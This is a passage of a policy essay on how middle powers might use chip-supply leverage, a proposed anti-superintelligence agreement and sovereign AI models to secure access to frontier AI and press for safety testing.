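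A small gap between the best AI models and their competitors gives governments more freedom but makes safety harder. A German ministry could insist on tests because it could choose among several suppliers. But if anyone could download a model almost as capable as the best one, a rule for frontier developers would protect people only until the downloadable models caught up. Leicht's advice to work on resilience would then look better than campaigning for foreign rules.

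Governments don't know how fast AI will progress or how large the leader's advantage will be, and the two can affect each other. If progress depends on enormous amounts of computing power, for example, it may be fast and also give the leader a larger advantage. The article concludes that leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. It cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that paid off. Taiwan needed decades to build that position, so a country that starts now may be too late if AI progresses quickly.

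This advice is meant to secure continued access. A government can ask for access and safety in the same negotiation, but every demand uses some of its bargaining power. Forethought also intends the chips-for-access exchange it proposes to help the US beat China, which could encourage Washington to put speed ahead of safety.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

The plan by Conjecture and ControlAI that Leicht considers hopeless would use the same leverage for a much more ambitious purpose, which is to prevent anyone, including the US and China, from building superintelligence. Middle powers that joined would accept limits on their own AI development and checks on their compliance. They would restrict trade with countries that refused to join, which would make staying out more expensive as the group grew. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate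 and ultimately treat the attempt as a threat that justified self-defence.

A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why the plan goes so far. It assumes that access to AI will overwhelmingly determine which countries win. In this view, once the best AI also improves AI the fastest, the leading country's advantage will keep growing until it can dominate all the others. A middle power that can't win this race would then have to trust a superpower to control its AI and keep its promises.

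This reasoning is plausible in Carnegie's Chokepoint World, but it depends on uncertain assumptions. The leader may never get a decisive advantage if cheap models stay close to the best ones. Members would also have to detect a secret project in time, control enough of the supply chain to slow it, and withstand American or Chinese retaliation. Most importantly, their governments would have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify a serious economic conflict.

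One way to test Leicht's objection, that members would gain by leaving, is to compare what a country adds by staying with what it gets by going. It stays if

Δp × V > A + R − T

Δp is how much a country's membership raises the agreement's chance of success, V is what the country would lose if the agreement failed, A is the value of a private deal with the US, R is the retaliation the country would avoid by leaving, and T is the cost of the trade restrictions the remaining members would impose.

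Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small country's membership raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and that the country values success at $10 trillion. Membership is then worth $10 billion to it. If leaving would bring a $20 billion deal, avoid $15 billion in American tariffs and cost $5 billion in lost trade with members, the country would gain $30 billion, so it leaves. A country with an essential chokepoint might raise the chance by 5 points, which would make staying worth $500 billion. That gives it a much stronger reason to stay, but it also gives the US much more reason to offer it a better deal.

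In this inequality, the disagreement depends on how high governments set V. Those that think failure would kill their whole population would set it so high that almost no private deal could tempt them. Leicht's objection is therefore strongest for governments that doubt the danger, and most current strategies suggest that their governments do. A visible disaster could change their minds, but a small country might still leave and expect others to do the work, because its own contribution to success would be tiny.

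An agreement limited to sharing incident reports and requiring the same test would be easier to maintain, because each member would still get useful warnings if others left. But it could not stop a determined superpower from building superintelligence.

### Would sovereign models help?

The June order strengthened the case for models that Washington can't switch off. According to Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*, the EU said the decision showed its need for "technological sovereignty". The heads of Mistral and Cohere made similar arguments at the summit, though both companies would profit if governments agreed.

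Besides training local experts, a sovereign model could help with safety in two ways. It could let a government refuse an American demand without losing all access to AI. It would also put at least one developer under local law, so the government could require tests and see whether they worked.

How much bargaining power a government gains from paying for its own AI model depends on how good that model is. If open models are nearly as good as the best American ones, the government can use those and gains little from paying for its own. If the gap is large, a national model several years behind would not protect a bank against the newest attacks. Semafor reported in June that Mistral was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, questions whether AI sovereignty is more than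 a "pipe dream" for middle powers, because frontier models may keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

A model good enough to replace American ones could also compete with them and speed up the race. That is a serious concern because Anthropic already makes any future pause depend on its lead over competitors. A model well behind the frontier would add little pressure to the race, but also little bargaining power.

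Governments can weaken this connection by attaching conditions to their funding. They could require outside testing before each release, keep the right to stop a training run, and fund research on safer designs, as Canada and Germany are doing with LawZero. It is less certain that they would enforce the conditions against a national champion during an AI race, especially if they owned shares in it.

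In a March 2026 essay, Leicht explored whether US allies could instead lure an existing frontier developer abroad. This would not add a competitor, but it would give the host country real authority over frontier AI. After June, however, it is hard to believe that Washington would let a leading developer take its most capable models with it.

On present evidence, dependence outweighs leverage whenever a mid-sized country seeks a major concession on its own. The US can cut off access to a model in hours, while these countries' strongest supply chokepoints would take months or years to hurt the US and would require help from allies who would suffer first. The balance is closer for safety requests that are easy to grant and for groups of countries that control several parts of the chip supply chain. Whether sovereign models would improve these countries' position is still mostly guesswork.

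The 150 organisations that lost access to Mythos in June could help measure the gap by running the same security checks with the best European and open models and comparing the flaws each one found. If the alternatives found nearly all of them, the US has less power over its allies than the loss of access suggested. Developers' records of release decisions would show an effect on the race if they had shortened a test because a European or Canadian model was catching up. The best evidence on leverage would come from a supplier such as the Netherlands or South Korea asking for a specific safety test in a supply or access agreement, and from whether the US accepted, refused or retaliated.
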